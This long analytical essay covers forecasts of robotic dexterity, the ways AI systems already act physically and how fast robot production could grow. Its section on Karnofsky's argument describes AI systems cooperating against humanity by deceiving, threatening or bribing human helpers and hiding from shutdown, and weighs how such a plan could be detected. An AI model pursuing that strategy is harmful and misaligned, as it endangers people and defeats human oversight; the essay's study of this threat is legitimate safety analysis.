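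The survey was more lenient in another respect, because researchers forecast when a task would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Nobody can observe this directly, so Rethink Priorities counted only public results, and acknowledged that this was probably too strict. Later scorings can also change the wording slightly. For example, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the task as folding laundry as well as the best humans. The verdict is the same for now, but a future robot could match the median employee, which is the survey's standard, without matching the best humans.

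Brooks forecast that dexterous robotic hands would be generally available "no earlier than 2030", but "generally available" is hard to interpret. Anyone can already buy a five-fingered hand with many joints, and AGIBOT's basic model costs $5,360. If such hands count, the forecast has already failed. Brooks presumably meant hands that can use their fingers skilfully on varied objects, in which case the forecast still stands.

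In August, Brooks wrote that humanoid companies film in "homes" that are really movie sets with wide, clear walkways. A month later, Figure tested its robots in 30 homes they had never entered. Even if that test counts as a demonstration, Brooks's forecast for homes holds, because he ruled out a demonstration only before 2026. But he had also said that his dates for products, 2030 for an expensive one and 2035 for an affordable one, were in real danger because there was no demonstration. That concern is now weaker, unless Figure's homes had no steps or clutter.

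The clearest case is Brooks's prediction that no US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He admits that the Waymo service he was riding in San Francisco by the end of 2024 looks and feels like one, but he doesn't count it because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. A passenger would say that his forecast failed, though an investor who needs to know how many staff a fleet requires might agree with Brooks.

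Household robots will raise the same problem. A robot that clears the table with occasional help from a remote worker would satisfy many customers, but its success wouldn't show that its policy can handle an ordinary home unaided.

### Open forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events and can revise their answers as often as they like. The site combines their answers into a community forecast. For questions about when an event will happen, the headline number is the median, the date by which forecasters collectively see a 50% chance that the event will have happened.

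Some of the questions below come from a robotics series that the Metaculus user exmateriae posted for Epoch AI.

| Question | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast found | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will machines match a kindergartner at building with LEGO? | September 2026 (in December 2024) | March 2027 (in November 2025) | 219 |
| When will someone develop a reliable and general household robot? | – | August 2032 (in November 2025) | 53 |
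| Will a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video cost under $20,000 before 2030? | 45% (in November 2025) | 74% (in July 2026) | 112 |
| When will Tesla's humanoids be available to US consumers? | – | May 2029 (in November 2025) | 161 |
| When will a robot on sale change diapers safely and reliably? | – | July 2041 (in November 2025) | 18 |
| Epoch series: when will general-purpose robots build a small house on their own? | – | August 2032 (in December 2026) | 16 |

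The LEGO forecast moved about six months later over 11 months, and it may be out of date. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* put a quarter of the probability before mid-June 2024, which had already passed. In November 2025, after only five more people had joined, they put a quarter before the end of April 2025, which had also passed. Unless forecasters believed a robot had already succeeded unnoticed, many of them had not revised their answers.

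A reader can roughly correct for this by removing the dates that have passed and rescaling the remaining probability. If the probability is spread evenly between the published quartiles, about 32% of it falls before mid-November 2025. The median of the remaining 68% is around the start of 2029, almost two years later than the headline date.

Even a correct date would be weak evidence about dexterity in general. LEGO bricks are rigid and come in known shapes, so a robot could practise on them for months, much as OpenAI's hand practised on one cube. The task in the question is also much easier than the one in the researchers' version, since a kindergartner can't build every LEGO set.

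The forecast on the $20,000 question has changed the most. Forecasters on Metaculus cite falling Chinese prices and Physical Intelligence's π0.7 as reasons for a higher probability. One also cites uncertainty about the resolution criteria, presumably because a loose reading makes "yes" more likely. The Unitree G1 already costs $13,500, so the price condition is easy to meet and the answer depends on what counts as learning from video. The headline wording doesn't specify how many tasks the robot must learn, how reliably it must do them, or whether it may also use other data. On a loose reading, a robot might qualify by learning to wave from a video, even if it couldn't wash dishes.

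The household question is closer to what most people care about, but "reliable" could mean 90% or 99.9%, and someone could develop such a robot without selling it. The diaper question, from the same set of Metaculus forecasts, requires a product that works safely on an infant, and its median is nine years later. Some of that gap reflects the difficulty of handling a wriggling child, and some reflects the extra time needed to make the product safe and bring it to market. With 18 forecasters, some of the gap may also be due to chance.

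The Metaculus date for Tesla's robots is a forecast of when they will be available, which doesn't require them to have any particular skill. Tesla could sell a robot that mostly walks and waves, or one that a remote operator controls.

The forecast for building a small house looks too early compared with the others. Its median, August 2032, is the same as the one for a household robot, although building a house requires far more varied work, and in February 2026 robots couldn't yet assemble flat-pack furniture. In 2023, AI researchers thought it would probably be more than ten years before robots could wire a house. The 16 forecasters may have had in mind a very simple house, or one designed for robots to build. The phrase "on their own" also doesn't specify who prepares the site and delivers the materials.

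Another question in the series is about the spread of robots in US households before 2033. The 18 forecasters expect 3.77 of its criteria to hold. That number doesn't show which criteria they expect to fail. Sales can also grow without much dexterity, as they have for robot vacuums.

Employment statistics would be harder to dispute, but they are a poor measure of what robots can do because employment also changes with wages, trade and the economy. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* covers US jobs that depend heavily on manual work, and has 35 forecasters.

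### Huang's "few years" and Brooks's ten

Experts disagree even more than the forecasting questions suggest. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* contrasts two statements from 2025. In March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said humanoids were "a few-years-away problem" rather than a five-years-away one. In September, Brooks wrote that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. His main reason was the lack of touch data.

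Like Brooks, Huang has a commercial interest in robotics, since Nvidia makes the chips used to train and run robots. Huang didn't specify a task, a price or a success rate, so he could claim to be right if humanoids were common in factories by 2029 but still couldn't fold a shirt. Brooks's claim is easier to test because he named a clear condition, profit.

Brooks's forecast may fail soon, depending on what "humanoid" means. CATL already uses humanoids to plug in battery connectors, and if they save the company money, Brooks was wrong within about a year. He could also be wrong by his own use of the word. In his January scorecard, he calls the Baxter and Sawyer robots humanoids, though they had arms but no legs, and writes that his former company delivered thousands of them to factories between 2012 and 2018. His forecast makes sense only if he now means robots with legs, or if those earlier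 robots weren't profitable or lacked even minimal dexterity.

The Metaculus forecast for a household robot falls between the two views. It gives a 25% chance by April 2029, which is roughly the few years Huang predicted. If we spread the probability evenly between the median and the upper quartile, June 2038, about 37% of the forecast's total probability falls after September 2035. The forecasters therefore give both men's views substantial probability, though a household robot is a harder goal than a profitable humanoid in a factory.

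Part of the disagreement comes from confusing research with deployment. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Mass adoption then typically takes 20 years or more even for software, and longer for hardware. So even if a robot works well in a laboratory in three years, as an optimist expects, it could still be rare in homes fifteen years from now.

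### Extrapolating a trend

The simplest way to forecast is to choose a measure of progress and extend its recent trend. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years.

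This method is too pessimistic if progress accelerates, and 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. For dexterity, the method can just as easily be too optimistic, because results usually improve fastest on practised tasks. A forecaster who extrapolated from Physical Intelligence's success with laundry or cables might expect household robots very soon, without having measured how well the robots work in unfamiliar homes.

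A more relevant starting point is the 44% failure rate in Figure's September 2026 test in unfamiliar homes. The table shows when failures would fall to lower levels at two assumed rates of progress.

| Failures halve every | 10% failures | 1% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Year | Late 2028 | Early 2032 |
| Two years | End of 2030 | Mid-2037 |

The first row fits Huang's view, and the last date fits Brooks's. Nobody knows which row is more accurate, because estimating a trend takes at least two comparable measurements and Figure has published only one. The 9% success rate of its other model on the same test can't serve as the second, because it shows the effect of different training rather than an earlier state of the technology. Progress may also slow as the easy failures disappear, and three chores are a small part of housework.

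### Comparing robots with self-driving cars

A second method is to find a similar technology and see how long it took. Self-driving cars are the usual choice, since they also had to move from good demonstrations to reliable work among people. Brooks has collected 20 predictions that executives and others made about them by 2017. The target dates for 18 of these had passed by the start of 2026, and by his account none of the 18 had come true.

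How long self-driving cars actually took depends on the starting date. Holson could buy a ride in 2024. That was 37 years after Brooks first saw a talk, in 1987, about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich, 17 years after a US government race through mock city streets in 2007 made the idea seem practical, and 15 years after Waymo's first cars in 2009.

The forecast is also uncertain because it depends on which robots are matched with which early self-driving cars. If the Berkeley towel folder of 2010 corresponds to the Munich car, a similar robotic product should arrive around 2047. If Figure's home tests correspond to Waymo's first cars, it should arrive around 2041. If the towel folder corresponds to Waymo's first cars, it should have arrived last year.

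There are good reasons to think household robots could develop either faster or slower than self-driving cars. A towel-folding robot can stop when it is unsure, and its developers have learning methods that didn't exist in 2009. But Scientific American notes that homes vary far more than highways, and Brooks points out that a driver controls only steering, power and braking, while a humanoid with five-fingered hands has around 80 joints.

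Self-driving cars also show how human help can hide unsolved problems until many robots need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm what to do at unlit traffic lights. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections. A company with thousands of household robots could face a similar backlog after a faulty software update.

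Comparing robots with self-driving cars probably makes forecasts too late, because people choose self-driving cars partly for being famously late. Other hardware has spread faster than sceptics expected. Brooks says he didn't foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years. Falcon 9 is a poor match for dexterous robots because it already worked and they don't yet, but it shows how much a forecast depends on the comparison chosen.

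### Splitting the problem into conditions

A third method is to list everything that has to go right and multiply the probabilities. Suppose a useful household robot needs an affordable body, skills that transfer to new homes, very few failures, safe behaviour around children, and cheap repairs. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met by 2032, independently of the others, the overall chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such conditions it would be 11%, so a forecaster can reach almost any low number by listing more conditions.

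It is usually wrong to assume that the conditions are independent. Policies that transfer well probably also fail less often, and a large market would make robot bodies and repairs cheaper. If the five conditions were always met or missed together, the chance of meeting all five would be 80% instead of 33%. Forecasters should therefore estimate the probability of each condition assuming that the earlier ones have been met, which is hard to do honestly.

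Some conditions may also turn out to be unnecessary. Holson expected his Olympic tasks to require three hardware advances, but robots did most of the tasks without them. If he had treated all three advances as necessary and given each a 50% chance within three months, he would have put the chance of success at about 13%.

Brooks uses a similar method in his January scorecard, which lists twelve things that a believer in humanoid companies' promises has to accept. These include that the robots can't recharge themselves, that every live demonstration of manipulation uses remote control, and that all plans for home robots involve a remote operator. The list is a useful check on hype, but it describes current weaknesses, which can disappear quickly. For example, Scientific American had already reported that UBTECH's Walker S2 can swap its own battery.

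This method can also err in the other direction if the forecaster leaves out a condition. A 2022 forecast might have considered motors, prices and AI models but missed the durability of robot hands, which now looks like one of the main obstacles.

### Whether errors run in one direction

Most of the forecasts about dexterity that were clearly wrong were too optimistic. Simon, the AI researchers who made forecasts about both laundry and LEGO, and Musk, who made forecasts about working robots, all expected success too soon. Holson was too pessimistic when he guessed that the hardest Olympic tasks would take a year or more, since robots did several of them in three months.

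Four of the five errors were optimistic, which is weak evidence that forecasts lean that way. If optimistic and pessimistic errors were equally common, at least four of the five would be optimistic 19% of the time. The five errors also aren't independent, since the laundry and LEGO forecasts came from the same survey. The 18 failed predictions about cars are more striking, but they concern a different technology and come mostly from executives who had reasons to promise early dates.

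Missed forecasts are also a biased sample, because the earliest dates come due first. Suppose ten people predict when a household robot will arrive, with dates from 2020 to 2065, and it arrives in 2040. In 2026, only the earliest dates have passed, and all of them were too early. A prediction of 2060 is as far off as a prediction of 2020, but nobody can tell yet. Until a robot achieves something, a list of missed dates can only contain predictions that were too early, so it will always make forecasters look more optimistic than they are.

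Errors in forecasts seem to depend more on the kind of claim than on a general bias. Forecasters have sometimes underestimated how soon a robot would do a specified task once or twice on video, as with the Olympics. They have usually expected robots to match people's speed, work in large numbers or handle anything they meet too early. This pattern fits the evidence that practised skills improve much faster than transfer, but it rests on only a handful of forecasts.

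The 2019 survey's ten-year forecasts, which gave a 55% chance for the laundry task and 58% for the LEGO task, reach their deadline in 2029. The question about a $20,000 robot closes at the start of 2030, which is also Brooks's earliest date for dexterous hands.

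## How AI systems act physically without dexterous robots

Brooks doesn't expect dexterous robot hands to be generally available before 2030, but AI systems can have physical effects without them. An AI system can command robots already on sale, choose experiments for an automated laboratory, steer a vehicle or hire a person. All four work to some extent in 2026, though people still do part of the work in each.

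### A slow planner and a fast policy

Many humanoids divide control between two AI models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026), one model plans the task and a vision-language-action model turns the plan into low-level commands. To clear a table, the planning model might issue the instruction "put the cup in the sink", wait while the vision-language-action model moves the arm, then check a camera image and choose the next instruction.

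The main reason for this split is speed. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. General AI models produce one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without extra reasoning, so they are 200 to 400 times too slow. Slow commands are less of a problem for an arm bolted to a table, because it won't fall over while the model works out the next one.

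A general model can also control a robot without a separate movement policy. *RoboARCade* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The model can write a program that runs the robot, or it can look at camera images and set each movement target itself. Berman and colleagues tried the second way with a simulated arm and kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model succeeded only 5.5% of the time, partly because it had trouble judging positions. When it could place a cursor on the camera image and get the distance to that point, its success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

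Models did far better when they supervised a pretrained policy and could accept, change or replace each action it proposed. But on familiar tasks, every model did worse than the policy did alone. Claude Mythos Preview, otherwise strong, did worse because it overrode good actions too often. On three new tasks that the policy never completed alone, Mythos Preview solved a significant share. A supervising model therefore seems most useful on tasks outside the policy's training.

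### Robots with no hands

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them roboticists, tried to make robot dogs retrieve beach balls. They worked in two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, compared with six for the other team, and took about half as long on the tasks both completed. Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the dog and its sensors, where incorrect advice online had misled the other team. Neither team got its dog to fetch the ball autonomously.

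In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 do the programming alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both teams had completed earlier, the model took just under 10 minutes on average. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it had taken 361.

The robot dog experiment is strong evidence that general models can set up unfamiliar hardware quickly, though the people they outpaced were beginners. It is weaker evidence of physical skill because none of the tasks required a new policy for moving the dog's legs. The model still failed to bring the ball back, which requires watching how the ball rolls after each nudge and adjusting the next one.

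*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models' planning without any manipulation, using a robot with wheels, a camera and a laser distance sensor but no arm. The six tasks were parts of delivering butter to someone, such as finding the packages, working out which one held the butter, and noticing that the recipient had moved. Each model attempted each task five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time, while three people using the same controls averaged 95%.

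With only 30 attempts, a score of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 59%, so the ranking of the better models is unreliable. The gap between models and people is much clearer. No model noticed that the recipient was missing, and one drove the robot off a step while trying to photograph the stairs. So poor hands were not the only obstacle in 2025. All the models were from that year, though, and planning has probably improved a good deal since.

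### Google's planners and a robot that plays poker

In April, Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a planning model for robots that can read a pressure gauge and call on other software. Its successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, followed in July. Hansen and Xu (2026) stress in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that robots have to time their decisions to match events around them. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model can tell when a task is complete or needs another try, and can divide work among several robots. The company says the new series can automate chores with hundreds of steps.

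Published scores are weak evidence of how often such chores succeed. Roo (2026) reports that ER 2 finds the right moment in a video with 91.3% accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds, and suggests that a robot could therefore stop pouring coffee at exactly the right moment. But if coffee flows at 50 ml a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late adds 48 ml, enough to overflow many cups. ER 2 can also hand a task to a human operator, so the robot may not have completed a finished chore autonomously.

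*DexHoldem* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) is a more informative test that combines a planner with a real hand. A Shadow hand, the same type OpenAI used in its Rubik's Cube work, handles cards and chips in Texas Hold'em poker. The team recorded 1,470 demonstrations of 14 basic actions, such as picking up a card or pushing a chip, and tested nine policies on 80 trials each. The best policy, π0.5, completed 61.2% of the actions, but only 47.5% without disturbing something else on the table. It picked up cards every time, yet pushed chips cleanly in only 25% of trials and pulled them cleanly in 15%.

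Chen and colleagues also tested whether general models could read the state of the game from a photograph. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got every required detail right in 49.1% of attempts. It recognised the shared cards on the table only 20.5% of the time, but almost always identified whose turn it was.

A system combining GPT-5.5 with the π0 policy finished only 4 of 33 rounds of poker, three of them without human help. It asked for help in 13 rounds. Retrying sometimes worked when the hand had stalled, but it couldn't fix a disturbed table, such as one where a card had landed face up. The system was weak at both manipulation and perception, and each error made the next step harder.

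### Direct control in autumn 2026

General-purpose models became much better at controlling robot arms directly during 2026. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) cites several studies in which models such as GPT-6 Astra outperformed policies built specifically for robots. The general-purpose models' performance depends heavily on the task.

*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) compared a general model with policies trained for robots. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) used RoboMME, a set of tasks that require the robot to remember what it saw earlier. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) drew manipulation tasks from 13 sources. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) introduced RoboWorld, a harder set of simulated tasks meant to resemble real physical work.

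| Test | Best success rate for a general model |
|---|---|
| RoboMME, tasks that depend on memory | 92.1% |
| EBench, short tasks | 73.2% |
| Manipulation tasks from 13 sources | 42% (76 of 182) |
| RoboWorld, 25 easier tasks | 32% |
| EBench, long tasks | 27.3% |
| EBench, precise tasks with a lot of contact | 11.3% |
| RoboWorld, 25 test tasks | 0% |

The models do best on tasks that mainly test memory or understanding, and worst on tasks that mainly test contact, precision or control of many joints. In RoboWorld, success rates were lower for robots with more degrees of freedom, and no model exceeded 20% on the easier tasks with an arm on a moving base. Missing sensor data may explain some of the trouble with precision, since GPT-6 Astra inserted a tube almost every time once it had touch readings.

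General models also seem to transfer better than trained policies. The success rate of the general model in EBench varied least across four kinds of changed conditions, and the model carried out a new combined instruction that both trained policies tested failed to complete. The two approaches are complementary, because a trained policy supplies the speed and precision that the general model lacks. *RoboQuest* (2026) notes that frontier models are often too expensive and too slow to deploy on robots, while the trained policy it tested sent 20 commands a second.

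### Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, machines move liquids between standard containers at known positions, so they need very little dexterity. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 chose recipes for making a protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's machines mixed the ingredients and measured the results. Over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making the protein by 40% compared with the best earlier result. People still handled the chemical supplies and improved the laboratory procedures.

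That is about 6,000 mixtures a round. A person preparing one a minute would need 100 hours per round, so the machines did a great deal of physical work. GPT-5 chose what to test next, which it could do without controlling any machine's movements.

The experiment covered one protein and one kind of reaction, both well suited to the equipment. An experiment that needed a new instrument, a repair or the handling of an awkward sample would require a technician. Automated laboratories therefore let an AI system do a lot of research, but only of the kinds supported by equipment that people have already built and keep running. Berman and colleagues think a fixed arm controlled by a language model is already plausible in laboratories and light manufacturing. Such an arm could somewhat widen the range of research.

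### Vehicles and drones

Vehicles are the most autonomous of the four routes because they mostly have to avoid touching things. Rivière and Denain report that mining companies use thousands of driverless trucks with little human oversight. Wheeled robots deliver food in parts of Japan, and underwater vehicles inspect pipes and cables without divers. One underwater vehicle costs $45,000 and can work at a depth of 300 metres.

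Most of these machines are still quite limited. Food delivery robots serve small zones and sometimes get stuck in the road, and many drones and underwater vehicles run for about two hours per charge. These machines can carry things and record their surroundings, but someone usually has to load, unload and repair them.

Specialised software steers these vehicles. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested whether general models could write such software themselves, using the task of finding and following a person in an office with a small drone. Andon Labs split the task into five parts, from mapping the office to keeping the person in view, and compared each of 15 models with software its staff had written with help from coding agents. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat that software on four of the five parts in its best runs, and on three on average.

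Fable 5 built an inaccurate map, so when it flew a real drone, it mistook a wall for a doorway and couldn't get from one room to another. This obstacle may not last long, because Anthropic and Andon Labs found that a model's average performance trailed the best single runs by about six months. The test took place in one office, with slow flight and few people, so it is weak evidence of how models would perform in harder environments.

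### Hiring people

An AI system can act physically by hiring people, who are more dexterous than any robot. In San Francisco, the AI safety company Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna a shop to run. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. It chose the products, prices and opening hours, and Fortune (2026) reports that it hired two full-time workers.

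Luna also made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, including one for candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay, and Blooloop notes that Andon Labs signed the lease. Luna was able to make the hiring decisions only because a human organisation had taken on the legal responsibilities.

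RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for single tasks such as making deliveries or taking photographs. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human* cites more than 518,000 sign-ups by the middle of that month, but sign-ups are a poor measure of completed work. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 parcel pickup that attracted 30 applicants and still wasn't done, and the Ars Technica reporter in *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. The company now describes larger projects, including a laundromat managed by AI, according to Y Combinator.

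These cases show that people will take instructions from an AI system for pay, but not yet that AI systems manage people well.

### The tenfold estimate

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar imagine AI becoming an excellent manager of manual workers. Workers would wear cameras and microphones while an AI system advised each of them, redesigned whole factories and coordinated large projects. Davidson and Hadshar call this AI-directed human labour and expect it to come before autonomous robot factories, because it requires only better thinking.

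They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold by multiplying three gains:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

The estimate of the first gain is based on studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker. Davidson and Hadshar also point out that US labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, but this is weak evidence because wages also vary with location, danger and seniority. The output studies are better evidence, but some of the difference in output comes from strength, health or practice, which advice can't quickly supply. On the other hand, good advice might help even the best workers improve.

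The second gain is based on the finding that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. AI could copy their planning, but not immediately their machines, locations or brands. This gain may also partly overlap with the first factor, which already includes better workers, because productive firms often attract them.

The third gain assumes that AI takes over office work and many of the people who did it move to manual jobs. Even if they were willing, they would need training and tools. Twice as many people can't drive the same number of forklifts at once, though they can work a second shift. In a common economic model, output is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power of about 0.6 when the equipment stays the same, so doubling the workforce would multiply output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

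The next table shows how much these doubts matter. The cautious figures for the first two factors are guesses.

| Factor | Davidson and Hadshar | Cautious figure |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Better organisations | 3 | 1.5 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total | 12 | 3.4 |

Even the lower total would be an enormous economic change, and it requires no progress in robotics. The gain would be one-time, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect how quickly it happens. Workers might also object to constant monitoring. Luna's scheduling errors suggest that AI managers are not yet as good as the best human ones.

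### Karnofsky's argument and the power to refuse

Holden Karnofsky considers a hostile version of the same idea in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes that AI systems can do whatever a person can do remotely with a computer, and that for some reason they work together against humanity. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He compares these copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet.

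Karnofsky argues that a population of AI systems would not need bodies at first and would acquire robots and weapons later. The systems could earn money online and gain human allies through persuasion, deception, threats or promises. These allies could own property and computers on their behalf, which would make the systems harder to find and shut down.

People asked to act for AI systems can refuse, notice what is happening or be stopped. Refusal alone is a weak defence, because the systems would need only some of the people they approached to agree. But the more people they approach, the more likely it is that someone will report them. Suppose 1% of those who learn the real purpose agree to help, and another 1% report it. Finding ten helpers would take about 1,000 approaches, and the chance that nobody reports any of them is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

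Deception weakens this defence, because someone who believes a job is ordinary has no reason to report it. But deception works best for small tasks that look normal. A large building project involves suppliers, officials and neighbours, any of whom may ask who is behind it. Authorities could also act against the human owners and employers. Andon Labs, for instance, could close Luna's shop by ending its role as employer and leaseholder.

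Karnofsky replies that warning signs might not be enough, since people in civil wars and revolutions can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of success. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who expects a long and obvious build-up, but the comparison is also partly reassuring, because governments have put down many revolts that they saw coming. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that vast numbers of AI systems would cooperate with one another and hide it. If many of them remained loyal to people, they could help detect the others.

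The argument shows that a lack of robot hands would not by itself keep a capable and hostile AI system from acting in the physical world, but not that such a system would win.

### Which scenarios have to wait for dexterity

Poor robotic dexterity hardly delays scenarios that would still be possible if people did all the manual work. These include AI-run businesses, AI-directed factories and much laboratory research. They also include the early stages of Karnofsky's scenario, as long as some people cooperate or don't realise whom they are helping. Driverless transport and aerial observation need little manual work apart from loading, charging and repairs.

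Poor robotic dexterity does delay scenarios in which people are unavailable, unwilling or too expensive to do the physical work. A household robot has little value if a person still has to do the chores, and a factory that needs workers to run it isn't autonomous. Poor dexterity would also hinder an AI system trying to survive without people, because it would have to maintain its own machines.

A secret plan is harder to carry out the more people it needs and the longer it needs them, because each person might quit, make a mistake or tell the authorities. A plan that needs five helpers for a week is therefore much easier to carry out than one that needs 5,000 technicians for years. Better robots would gradually reduce the number of people needed, so they could make such plans easier long before they are as dexterous as a person.

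## How fast capable robots could multiply

Suppose that at the end of 2027 a company builds a robot that can do most manual work as well as a person. The company could copy the robot's policy within hours, but it would still have to manufacture every body. The effects of the breakthrough would depend at first on how fast ordinary factories could produce robots, and later on how well robots could build more robots.

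### Production in 2025 and 2026

In the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate 2025 production of five kinds of robots. The doubling times in the table are for annual production, not for the number of robots in use.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
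| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the humanoid trend continued, manufacturers would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't consider the trend reliable. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing rather than useful work.

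Growth has slowed only a little in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year. The same firm counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, 2026 shipments will total about 54,000, which is 3.4 times the 2025 figure and equivalent to doubling about every seven months.

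Counts of humanoid robot shipments are rough. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one estimate of 19,100 worldwide and another of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, put the Chinese figure above 40,000.

Most buyers still don't use humanoids for manual work. Counterpoint found that over 60% of shipments in the first half went to entertainment, research and data collection, compared with 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, or only about 4,000 robots for the last two combined. Without a breakthrough, growth may slow considerably. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports a forecast of 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which implies annual shipments doubling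 about every 16 months.

### Factories and reducers

Denain and Rivière estimate that a company with unlimited money could build a robot factory in China in 6 to 9 months. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, though a car maker could convert an existing plant in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. Building the factories would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

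Most components wouldn't hold production back. Manufacturers already make billions of cameras and bearings a year, far more than robots would need. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gearing in a robot's joints. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation has six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, and the world makes about 3 million and 2 million of these a year:

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids

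2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids

The real limit is lower for now, because the calculation leaves no reducers for other uses, such as industrial arms. But reducer makers can expand fairly easily, because reducers need tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres of computer chips, and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect current plans to at least quadruple output by 2030, and think a surge in demand could multiply it by 10 to 30.

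Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. The 500,000 estimate assumes a robot with simple hands and about 22 reducers, including about 12 strain wave gears, a compact type that fits in wrists and fingers. Tesla's current Optimus probably has roughly 50 actuators across both hands. Denain and Rivière give that number for each hand, but Musk spoke of 26 in each arm. If each actuator needs its own reducer, adding 50 would bring the total to about 72, a little over three times as many.

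If all 50 were strain wave gears, the current supply of 12 million a year would equip only about 190,000 humanoids. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the others, so existing suppliers might not have the right machinery. A pair of hands with 13 degrees of freedom each, like the new Atlas's, would roughly double the number of reducers instead of tripling it. Robots with simple grippers would avoid the problem, and Denain and Rivière think such robots could do much of the early work in warehouses and light manufacturing.

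### After a jump in demand

To estimate how fast production could grow after a breakthrough, Denain and Rivière looked at wars and other sudden shocks. For example, US production of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

Denain and Rivière then imagine a shock at the end of 2027, when humanoid production might be 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months. Production in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 64,000, is roughly on course for that. Doubling every nine months means growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the shock would raise that factor to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years at those rates, production would be between 9 million and 34 million a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

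Their final estimates are lower because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories and would have to wait for reducers. They consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably simple hands.

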